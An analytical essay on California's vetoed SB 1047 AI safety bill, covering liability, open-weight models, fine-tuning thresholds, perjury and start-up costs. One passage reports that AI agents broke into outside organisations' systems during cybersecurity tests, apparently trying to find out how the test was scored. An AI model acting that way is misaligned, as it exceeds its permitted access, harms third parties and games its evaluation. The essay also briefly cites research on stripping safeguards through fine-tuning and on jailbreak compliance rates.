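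Lawfare agrees with the bill's supporters that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, and takes that duty to cover everyone foreseeably put at risk. Consistent with this, Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that no statute exempts software in general from tort liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants to go much further than SB 1047 and apply strict liability, the rule for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, so that even careful developers would have to pay for harm.

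### "Materially enable" and public information

The August amendments also limited when a developer would have been responsible for what other people did with its model. They replaced "enabled" with "materially enabled" and excluded harm from publicly available information. Mowshowitz explained that "materially" was meant to rule out small contributions, so the model's help had to be significant and not available to the attacker another way.

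The California Legislature did not define "materially enabled." The supporter who wrote *My takes on SB 1047* consulted a law professor recommended by one of the bill's sponsors about its meaning, then applied it to a range of cases. A model that gave a terrorist the same advice as a search engine would not have materially enabled the attack. A model that halved the cost of a weapon probably would not have either, because a determined terrorist would have paid the full price. A model that cut the cost to a hundredth probably would have, as would one that gave help no human expert would agree to give. These are one person's estimates, and a court could have drawn the line elsewhere.

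In one hypothetical case, a man with no scientific training spends four months trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. Each time he fails, he describes the result to a covered model, which works out what he did wrong. Textbooks explain the general method but can't diagnose his mistakes, and any scientist he asked would call the police. He eventually succeeds, and hundreds of people die. The attack would have met SB 1047's definition of critical harm because it used a biological weapon, caused mass casualties, and would have failed without the model's help, which he could not reasonably have found elsewhere. The state would still have had to prove that the developer broke one of its duties under the bill, for example by testing carelessly.

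In the second case, a criminal gang uses the same model to write convincing emails to the staff of a hospital chain. An employee opens an attachment, and ransomware that the gang bought elsewhere closes the hospitals and causes $600 million of damage. The hospitals would probably count as critical infrastructure, and the damage is above the bill's threshold. But the case doesn't meet the bill's definition of critical harm, because the model neither conducted the attack nor gave precise instructions for it, and the gang could have written the emails without help. The case would have met the definition if the model had broken into the network and shut it down itself.

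The exclusion for public information covered anything "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. Commenters on *My takes on SB 1047* disagreed about how much this excluded. One said courts assume an ordinary person knows very little, so a developer might be liable because its model explained published research clearly, while a YouTube teacher who explained it equally well to the same person would not be. Another replied that the test was what an ordinary person could access, which is far more than they know, especially now that cheap chatbots can explain technical papers. This commenter also thought the YouTube comparison failed because a video is the same for every viewer, while a chatbot can coach one person through a plan.

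The second commenter's reading fits the wording better, but it has an odd consequence. A free model below the bill's thresholds would have counted as a public source, so the exclusion would have grown as small models improved. The developer of a large model could have defended itself by showing that a small one gave the same answer, but not by showing that a rival's covered model did. SB 53, the California law of 2025, changed this. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the information must be available "in a substantially similar form" from something other than a foundation model, the general term for large models with many uses. The summary also includes the words "foreseeable and material risk", which make foreseeability part of the definition itself.

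### What developers have since predicted and measured

Most leading developers now publish a system card with each major release, describing the model's tests and risks. Several of these cards assign levels to the dangers that SB 1047 listed. In July 2025, after Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 that May, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, also as a precaution. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.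 On September 1, two days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI named it the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level.

The companies named the dangers in these documents before release, which makes it very hard to argue that developers cannot predict the kinds of misuse their models could face. But the documents don't show that a developer can predict an attack or how likely one is. Several of the ratings mean only that testers could not rule out a danger.

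A company that has warned publicly that its model might help someone build a weapon cannot easily claim in court that it didn't foresee such a use. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort suits can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society depends on them to find. Narayanan and Kapoor had described a similar incentive in 2024, writing that a company that could not prevent a misuse would be better off not discovering it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact isn't enough and that government bodies or neutral experts should be involved beforehand. SB 1047's compulsory tests and audits would have limited a company's freedom to avoid looking for risks, although the test records would also have been evidence against it.

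Whether a model had "materially enabled" an attack would have depended on how much it helped the attacker, which researchers have tried to measure with randomized trials. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to complete written tasks on making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study measured only a few hours of searching for information, when an attacker would also need a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

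Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a larger effect on a written task. Small groups of roughly eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model without its safeguards averaged 63 percent. The exact gap is uncertain because there were so few participants, and writing a good plan is much easier than producing a weapon.

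*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled a standard method of making viruses. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly gave some of them the internet alone and others the internet and leading AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, or about four people and five. On one of the individual tasks, growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely,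 to 2.62.

A developer accused of helping a novice in 2025 could have cited this trial in its defence as useful but not conclusive evidence, because so few participants finished the sequence that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Models have improved since then, and there seems to have been no comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models. Results from novices are also weak evidence about the well-resourced attackers in Anthropic's 2026 system card, who would already have trained staff and equipment. But the trials do answer part of the foreseeability objection, because they show that a developer can investigate how much its model helps without knowing who will misuse it.

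Ng's comparison leaves out harm that a developer's own AI causes without a customer or criminal being involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations. In August METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

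OpenAI would have had trouble predicting that motive. But both companies were testing the agents' ability to hack, so here too the kind of harm, a break-in, was foreseeable. A careful tester would have checked that the agents could not reach outside systems.

SB 1047 would have only partly covered such incidents, because its ban and its pre-release duties did not apply to a model still being tested. Its pre-training duties would have applied, and so would its 72-hour reporting rule if the break-in had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A law that regulated only what customers do with AI would not have covered these incidents at all.

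## Whether the duty would have discouraged open-weight releases

A company that runs its model on its own computers can keep taking care after release, for example by closing the account of someone who asks about nerve agents or by changing the model when users find a way around its safeguards. A company that publishes the weights cannot do this for copies people have downloaded. Meta cannot recall a downloaded Llama model, see what anyone types into it, or stop a user from fine-tuning it to answer questions that Meta trained it to refuse. For such a developer, reasonable care comes down largely to whether it publishes the weights at all, and opponents of SB 1047 expected lawyers to advise against publishing.

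Removing a model's safeguards costs little. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI could monitor or switch off. Nobody can monitor or switch off the fine-tuning of a downloaded copy, and Andrew Ng wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that there was no known defence against it.

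### What opponents feared losing

Meta warned in a letter that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems* (Nguyễn, 2024). Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI, had objected to the April draft in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). If the law made the creators of general-purpose tools liable, he wrote, such tools could not be created "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams". He also argued that the public would be less safe, because outside experts can examine an open model and find its faults, and because nearly all academic research on AI, including safety research, is built on open source.

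Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the...*, asked how universities would train students without access to suitable models and data. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill favoured closed models, and that open models widen competition and let governments and the public inspect them.

These benefits are real, but the bill threatened only some of them. Students and start-ups could have kept using every open model below the thresholds, and Li herself acknowledged that academic models fell below them. The loss would have come later, if companies stopped publishing their largest models and outsiders could study only weaker ones. Senator Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 20, 2024) that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements. That was true, but it didn't answer people who wanted Meta to keep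 releasing its best models openly.

### The shutdown requirement

Li called the requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down a "kill switch". She thought people would hesitate to build on a program that somebody might delete. Wiener had already written in his open letter that the requirement ended once a developer published a model, and so was easier on open developers than on closed ones. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise told the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

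They were describing what they intended, but the bill's text did not yet match. In the July 3 version on LegiScan, a full shutdown meant stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The condition about control applied only to the derivatives, as Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out on August 2. Later that month the legislature extended the condition to covered models, so the final text, in AGORA's copy, refers to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

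Li's objection therefore had some basis in the text when she published it on August 6, but none in the enrolled bill. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply to her, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that the requirement did not apply to open-source models outside the developer's control. Gandhi made the same point for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, in *Setting the Record Straight*, after eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* addressed an earlier draft, which the Alliance read as requiring developers to halt every derivative model.

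Andreessen Horowitz also argued that a developer would have to build the shutdown switch before training, when it could not know whether the model would be covered, so every model would need one. This argument seems weak, because a company about to spend more than $100 million on computing generally knows it. The firm's other argument was that hackers could exploit a switch as they exploit deliberate weaknesses in encryption. That would be a serious problem for a remote switch hidden inside published weights, but a company that controls all the copies can shut the model down by stopping its servers.

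The separate shutdown rule for cloud operators could still have affected users of open models, but only if they rented enough computing power to train a covered model. A student renting a single processor would have been far below that level.

### Who answered for a modified copy

The bill's second response to the open-source community was to treat anyone who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough as the developer of a new model, for which the original developer was no longer responsible. The July text set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, with no minimum dollar cost.

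The committee's staff had doubted in June that the original developer could guarantee safety all the way up to that threshold. They compared it with leaked figures for GPT-4, which they warned might be unreliable. The figures suggested that OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is 65 million times fewer, so a user could change a model's behaviour long before becoming responsible for it.

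In August the legislature added a $10 million cost threshold. Gandhi said the new rule made a fine-tuner responsible once its training costs exceeded $10 million, but the enrolled text also required the fine-tuner to meet the computing threshold. The table below uses a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Cost | Status in the enrolled text | Who answers for the result |
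|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 operations | $40 million | New covered model | The fine-tuner |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | $20 million | Covered model derivative | The original developer |
| 5 × 10^24 operations | $5 million | Neither, if read literally | Unclear |

The last row comes from an oddity in the bill's drafting. A fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". The same dollar wording makes sense as a minimum in the definition of a new covered model, but in the definition of a derivative it excluded any fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less. Under a literal reading, the original developer would have been responsible for a stranger's $20 million fine-tuning project but not for a 20-cent one, which is the kind a terrorist would use.

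The drafters probably did not intend this gap, and a court might have closed it, since the bill required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Meta could have replied that a company is entitled to rely on the words of a law under which it can be fined. The gap would also have grown if computing became cheaper. At 25 cents per 10^18 operations, a fine-tuning run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations would cost $8.75 million and would create neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

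A cautious lawyer would not have relied on the gap anyway. The safety protocol had to explain how the developer's tests addressed "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. The ban on risky releases also applied to harm that the original covered model would "materially enable". If a terrorist spent a few dollars removing the safeguards from a model Meta had published and then used it in an attack, the Attorney General could have argued that Meta's model had materially enabled the attack.

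### An open-source seat on the board

The bill would also have given the open-source community one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models. Members could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, which would have excluded Meta employees who held shares. The open-source member could have argued for higher computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the duty of care.

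The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the advisory committee on open-source AI, whose guidelines Andreessen Horowitz had objected to. In their letter of August 8, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face had complained that the bill defined an open-source model too narrowly, because many developers publish weights with some restrictions on use. The final text contained no such definition. They had also complained that a developer would have to name tests sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" about other people's modified copies. This complaint mostly no longer applied, since the final text required a testing procedure that took reasonable care. Mozilla still warned on August 30, after the bill had passed, that it might seriously harm open source.

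### When publishing the weights might have been unlawful

Mozilla still had reason to worry about the enrolled bill, which limited some duties, including shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reporting, to copies that the developer controlled. The duty to implement safeguards and the ban on releases had no such limit. A developer had to consider whether there was an unreasonable risk that its model, or a derivative controlled by someone else, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

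For an open-weight model, the answer depends mostly on what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. A developer could have published a model that would then give an attacker little beyond what textbooks and search engines offer. Publishing would probably have been unlawful if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and the developer had no safeguard that would survive fine-tuning, though a closed company might have been allowed to sell access to the same model behind filters.

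Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said it was essentially impossible for AI companies to track what people change.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (July 2024) suggested that not releasing the weights might be the only way to comply. It also quoted Zvi Mowshowitz's answer: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." The two sides nearly agreed that the bill would discourage developers from releasing the weights of dangerous models, but they disagreed about how many models would be dangerous and whether a company's lawyers would also advise against releasing others.

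One of the August changes made it easier to publish a model. The July text banned a release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the enrolled text changed "can" to "will". Any capable model can contribute to a disaster in some imaginable way, so the July wording would have worried a cautious lawyer much more.

Cyberattacks are a harder case than biological weapons, for which a developer may be able to leave out the most dangerous knowledge and keep nearly everything else. Understanding AI compared a language model with a truck, which people occasionally turn into a bomb but which nobody would ban. A published model might help criminals cause $500 million of damage to a power company, and also help thousands of other companies find and repair the same weakness. It was unclear whether the developer could have cited those benefits in its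 defense. The bill did not mention benefits, but courts applying ordinary negligence law consider how useful the defendant's conduct was, so the developer could probably have made the argument.

Some later research suggests that a safeguard could last after a model's weights are published, which was doubtful when Ng wrote. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, several of them from EleutherAI, filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological-threat text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a frontier model might infer some of what had been filtered out.

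Meta has since adopted a similar limit. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, commits the company not to release a model that it assesses as high-risk for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons until it has reduced the risk. Meta decides what counts as high risk and can rewrite the framework, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court. Still, Meta's commitment makes it hard to argue that a rule against publishing dangerous weights would prevent developers from publishing weights at all.

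### Open models since 2024

SB 1047 would not have restricted the best-known open model of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta trained the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 percent of the bill's computing threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. The bill would have affected larger models that companies had not yet trained.

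In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the risks of open weights did not justify restrictions for the time being. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it advised the government to monitor those risks. Lofgren cited this kind of advice in her letter to Wiener. The agency also thought there was too little evidence to rule out restrictions later and wanted the government to collect more. SB 1047's tests would have produced some of that evidence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to open models and let developers decide whether to publish.

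No American law has since imposed a duty of care on publishing weights, so companies' choices show what they do without one. Meta has become less open. It published Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had argued that open source would spread AI more evenly and safely across society. Meta did not publish the weights of Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026, but in August it released a different model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026).

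Safety may explain part of Meta's change, but money probably does too. A company that spends many billions of dollars on computing has a reason to sell access to its best model. This weakens the prediction that leaving developers alone would keep the largest models open, but it doesn't show that a duty of care would have been harmless, since Meta might have published even less under one.

OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's researchers then fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker would, and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" danger level.

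SB 1047 would have required something similar for a covered model, and the testing did not prevent the release. But the models weren't close to the bill's thresholds. OpenAI reported that training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost roughly $4 million to $6 million at $2 to $3 an hour. The models were also weaker than OpenAI's best closed models. OpenAI did not face the harder decision of whether to publish a model that fails the test.

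Open models still trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. A year later, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average gap at about three months. On a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late September 2026 with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest score Xiaomi reported for an open-weight model. Understanding AI had warned that SB 1047 would produce a stronger closed tier and a weaker open one. A similar divide exists without the bill, although the open models are still capable.

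### Whether restriction would have helped Chinese developers

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. The fear for open models is that if American companies stop publishing weights, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones instead.

Much of that has happened without SB 1047. In Xiaomi's September comparison, the open models just behind its own, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, also came from Chinese companies. Opponents cannot easily say that the veto secured the American lead, though they can say that a duty of care would have made the American position even worse.

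Another argument for keeping American open models competitive is safety. In September 2025, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. If careful developers stop releasing open models, users may switch to models from less careful ones. The practical difference is smaller for published weights, because a determined attacker can remove the safeguards from American or Chinese models.

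SB 1047's definition of a developer did not require any connection with California, as Andreessen Horowitz had complained, so a Chinese company that trained a covered model would have owed the same duties as Meta. But the Attorney General would have struggled to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States. American firms would therefore have had to follow rules that some rivals could ignore, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. An American company that copied DeepSeek's cheap approach would have had no duties under the bill.

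The exclusion for public information would have reduced the disadvantage when the Chinese model was below the thresholds, but it did not apply to information from another covered model. If a Chinese company had spent more than $100 million on a model and published the weights, Meta could not have cited that model under the exclusion, even though attackers could download it.

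## Whether the bill would have burdened start-ups and exposed founders to prosecution

Most of the founders who campaigned against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 were building products on models that other companies had trained. The bill was aimed at those companies, but two warnings gave the founders a reason to worry about it. Andreessen Horowitz said that it would soon apply to start-ups, and Y Combinator said that developers could go to jail under it.

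Y Combinator gave its warning in a June letter to Wiener and two other legislators. More than 140 AI founders signed it, according to Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signatories included firms in health care and finance. They objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse and that its computing threshold would go out of date. They also thought its shutdown rule could amount to a ban on open-source AI and that its wording left too much for judges to interpret.

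How true the warnings were depends on the date, because legislators rewrote several of the relevant clauses in August.

| What founders heard | Under the July text | Under the enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | False | False |
| Company officers could face criminal charges over certificates they sent to the state | True, if they knowingly lied | False |
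| Anyone who modified a covered model would owe a developer's duties | False | False |
| Fine-tuning could make a company a developer whatever it cost in dollars | True, above 3 × 10^25 operations | False |
| Early-stage start-ups routinely spent enough on training to qualify | False | False |
| The bill would cover more companies as models grew | True | True |
| Compliance would weigh more on small covered developers than on large ones | True | True |

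### How many companies would have qualified

In its August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the training costs of even early-stage AI start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million, citing the many start-ups, including several in its own portfolio, that had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the bill's thresholds applied to the computing used to train a single model, which had to cost more than $100 million and exceed 10^26 operations, regardless of how much money the company had raised. A company could have raised $300 million and trained five models at $50 million each without having any obligations under the bill.

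In 2024 no released model met both conditions. Stanford University's AI Index, working with Epoch AI, estimated that at cloud prices the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million and that for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model about $170 million, both well past the dollar threshold. But Epoch AI put Gemini Ultra at roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, half the computing threshold, and Llama 3.1 used fewer.

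These estimates imply a price of around $4 per 10^18 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $400 million. In 2024 the computing threshold was therefore harder to reach than the $100 million floor, which would have mattered once computing became cheaper.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that models would grow. It cited Epoch AI's figure that training compute was increasing about fourfold a year, which would have taken a model of Llama 3.1's size past 10^26 operations within a year. But the firm used the wrong threshold to count the models already affected. It listed Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4 as exceeding 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The threshold for training a new model was 10^26 operations, more than three times as high.

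The firm also compared the bill with the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than today's smartphones. That is a good objection to a rule based on computing alone, and the March draft was close to such a rule. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform about as well as one, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. By June legislators had added the $100 million floor, so small companies would have fallen outside the bill as computing became cheaper.

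By 2026 the bill would have applied to several companies, almost certainly including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and perhaps a few others, some of them Chinese. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with several times 10^26 operations, and later that year it projected that about ten models would have passed 10^26 by 2026. Developers seldom publish these figures any more, so the number of companies is a guess.

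The inclusion of xAI partly supports Andreessen Horowitz's objection. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz joined its $6 billion funding round in May 2024. Any law on frontier AI will cover some young companies that raise billions of dollars to develop it. Wiener's statement that start-ups "aren't covered" was therefore too strong, though it was true of nearly every company that signed Y Combinator's letter.

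SB 53, California's 2025 law, considers a developer's revenue as well as its computing. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter reporting duties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A well-funded newcomer with few customers therefore has lighter duties than Google, whereas SB 1047 would have treated them alike.

### Start-ups that modify someone else's model

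Andreessen Horowitz's argument about fine-tuning was better, though overstated. The July 3 text on LegiScan set no minimum cost for the fine-tuning that made a company a developer, only a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That much fine-tuning would have cost about $120 million at 2024 prices. At a tenth of those prices, it would have cost about $12 million, which a successful start-up might spend. From 2027 the proposed Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the threshold, with no minimum cost to limit the change. Brookings called the firm's claim a misreading of the word "developer", which seems too harsh on this point.

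The criticism does fit the firm's next claim, that the bill would apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". The bill's definition of a covered model derivative included lightly modified copies, but its duties fell only on developers. A start-up that connected a covered model to its own billing software would have produced a derivative without becoming a developer.

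In August the $10 million floor settled the objection about cheap fine-tuning. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a start-up that fine-tuned an open model would also have had to count only its own fine-tuning under the amended bill. This mattered to small firms because they may not know how much fine-tuning earlier users have done.

### The perjury clause

Y Combinator's claim about jail had some basis in the bill. The July text required a covered developer to submit an annual certificate under penalty of perjury. The certificate was much like the enrolled bill's compliance statement and included the developer's assessment of how its safety protocol might fail. A senior officer, who at a young company is often a founder, had to sign the certificate and explain how he or she had checked it.

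In California a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true something material that they know is false. The maximum sentence is four years. Under the state's standard jury instruction, someone who actually believed the statement was true is not guilty, even if they were mistaken.

Suppose the chief technology officer of Larkfield, the invented developer with the cheap biology tests, had accurately certified those tests and their results, and a terrorist had then used the model in a way that nobody at the company had imagined. The officer would not have committed perjury, however poor the tests were. He would have committed perjury if he had certified that the two biologists got no dangerous instructions out of the model when in fact they had.

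Y Combinator was wrong to write that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the sentence "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, as it does on a tax return or a driver's licence application, and that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". Andreessen Horowitz had earlier described the perjury clause more accurately in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, which said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could send a developer to jail.

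*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published on the site of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, raised a more careful version of the worry. It questioned how a developer could swear to having "appropriate" protections when even leading researchers disagreed about which protections were appropriate. This objection has some force because California law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who certified without reservation that the company's defences would stop any attacker would have taken a risk. The obvious precaution was to write what the company had tested and what it was unsure of, much of which the certificate called for anyway.

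The problem had been worse in the spring, when a developer claiming the limited duty exemption had to do so under penalty of perjury before training the model. The trade group Chamber of Progress complained that companies would have to affirm a product's safety before they could test it. The complaint was fair until the exemption was removed in June.

In its August 2 reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct but said that the legal standard was willfulness, meaning a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts. It argued that officers would have to decide which risks to list and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out a dire consequence, however unlikely.

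This does not follow, because the jury instructions the firm cited define mental states for crimes in general, and perjury also requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. Leaving out a remote possibility is not a lie unless the officer knowingly claims that an incomplete list is complete. The firm also objected that no software developer had ever had to swear to a product's risks before selling it, but under the July text the first certificate was due after release.

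The remaining concern was that prosecutors might abuse the perjury clause. Brookings reported warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might use it against a company, and an investigation can do damage without a conviction. It also noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. *Block SB 1047*, an opponent's post on the blog From the New World, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that jailing people under the wider perjury offence would cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fiscal staff routinely attach such estimates to bills that widen a crime, and a sum that size would pay to jail only a few people.

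The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, so an officer who lied would have faced only the existing law on false documents sent to public agencies. Brookings thought this might make little difference in practice because perjury convictions were rare. But the amendments removed the only clause that could have supported claims that founders might go to jail.

### Compliance costs and the largest companies

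Andreessen Horowitz also argued that regulation helps the companies that can most easily pay to comply with it. Large software companies have "armies of lawyers", it wrote, while start-ups must hire expensive outside counsel and spend most of their money on computing. For the claim about computing, it cited a news report that OpenAI, which is not a typical start-up, might lose $5 billion in 2024.

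The firm did not estimate the cost of compliance. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs for startups" but did not give a figure either. A coalition letter reproduced by Geek News Central objected to the fees that would have funded the Frontier Model Division. The July text capped those fees at the reasonable cost of running the programme, and both the fees and the division were dropped in August.

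The closest published estimate of the compliance work is for New York's RAISE Act, a later law on frontier developers. In 2025 Will Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, had several AI models read the bill and estimate the hours required. The estimates for the first year ranged from roughly 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $200 an hour, the upper figure comes to about $560,000, just over half a percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. These figures are guesses by language models, and nobody seems to have checked them against a company's accounts. SB 1047's yearly audits and tests would have added to the cost.

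If complying with SB 1047 had cost $5 million a year, that would have equaled 5 percent of the computing cost of a $100 million model and half a percent for a $1 billion model. The burden would therefore have been heavier for smaller covered developers. A company that spent $90 million on computing would have paid nothing, so the bill would have helped it relative to its covered rivals.

The bill's threshold exempted ordinary start-ups, so the bill would not have entrenched large companies against them. The claim could still hold for a challenger about to train its first model above the threshold, which would have had to build a safety programme from nothing and would have had fewer assets than a large company to cover damages after a disaster.

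Transformer noted that opponents portrayed the bill as a ploy by market leaders to protect themselves. The leaders lobbied against it, which is decent evidence that they did not expect to gain from it. This isn't conclusive, because a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule hurts its rivals more.

Most of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter had more reason to worry as customers of AI developers. Andreessen Horowitz warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the Attorney General had it shut down. Under the July text, a court could order a shutdown only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final bill no longer listed shutdown as a remedy, though a court could still have restricted a model by injunction.

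The July text would also have protected these customers. It required developers that sold access to a covered model, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices, and it barred them from unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or access. Published prices would have let a start-up see whether a larger competitor was getting a better deal. The legislature deleted the uniform-price requirement in August after, according to Calvin, both start-ups and larger companies raised concerns about its unintended consequences.

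## The argument that AI companies would leave California

In its June letter to Wiener, Y Combinator also predicted that the bill would create "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California", because companies outside the state would be free of its burden. By late August many other opponents were predicting departures, but they variously meant that companies would move their headquarters or engineers, that founders would start new companies elsewhere, or that companies would stay where they were and refuse to offer a model to Californians.

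### Headquarters, engineers, founders and products

Andreessen Horowitz wrote mostly about headquarters and large sites. It told Wiener on August 2 that Apple, HP and Tesla had already "sought refuge" from California. The news reports it cited describe three different decisions. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had split from HP in 2015, moved its own to Houston to save money and recruit staff. Apple kept its headquarters in Cupertino and announced a $1 billion campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina. The companies announced these plans in 2020 and 2021, so none of them was reacting to an AI safety bill. A company can also move its headquarters without moving its engineers, and in 2023 Tesla chose Palo Alto for its global engineering headquarters.

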